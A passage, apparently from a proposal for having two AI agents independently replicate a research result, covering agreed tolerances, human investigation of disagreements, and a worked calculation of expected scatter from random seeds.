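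5. Both sides agree in advance how far the two results may differ and how precise the check must be. This is also a proposal for AI agents, although physicists routinely calculate the expected difference between two analyses.
6. If the results disagree, a person investigates instead of letting the agents vote. Kirgis and colleagues tested expert judgement of agents' papers, but not of disagreements between two agents.

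None of these studies tested all six steps together.

The two sides should base the agreed tolerance on the expected scatter. Suppose each side trains five models with the old method and five with the new one, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between random seeds. The average of five scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45 points, and the gain has one of √2 × 0.45, or 0.63. If the two sides' errors are independent, the difference between their gains has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.63, or 0.89. A tolerance of two standard deviations would be about 1.8 points, so a second result between 1.2 and 4.8 would agree with the claimed gain of 3 points. New test questions add scatter, which both sides should include before they set the tolerance.

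If the second result is only 0.5 points, an investigator can swap one part at a time. They can run the first program with the new seeds and questions to see whether the gain depended on a lucky selection, then run the second program with the original seeds and questions to see whether the two programs differ. If the gain appears only with the first program, the investigator still has to find out whether that program contains an error or the written description left out an important step.
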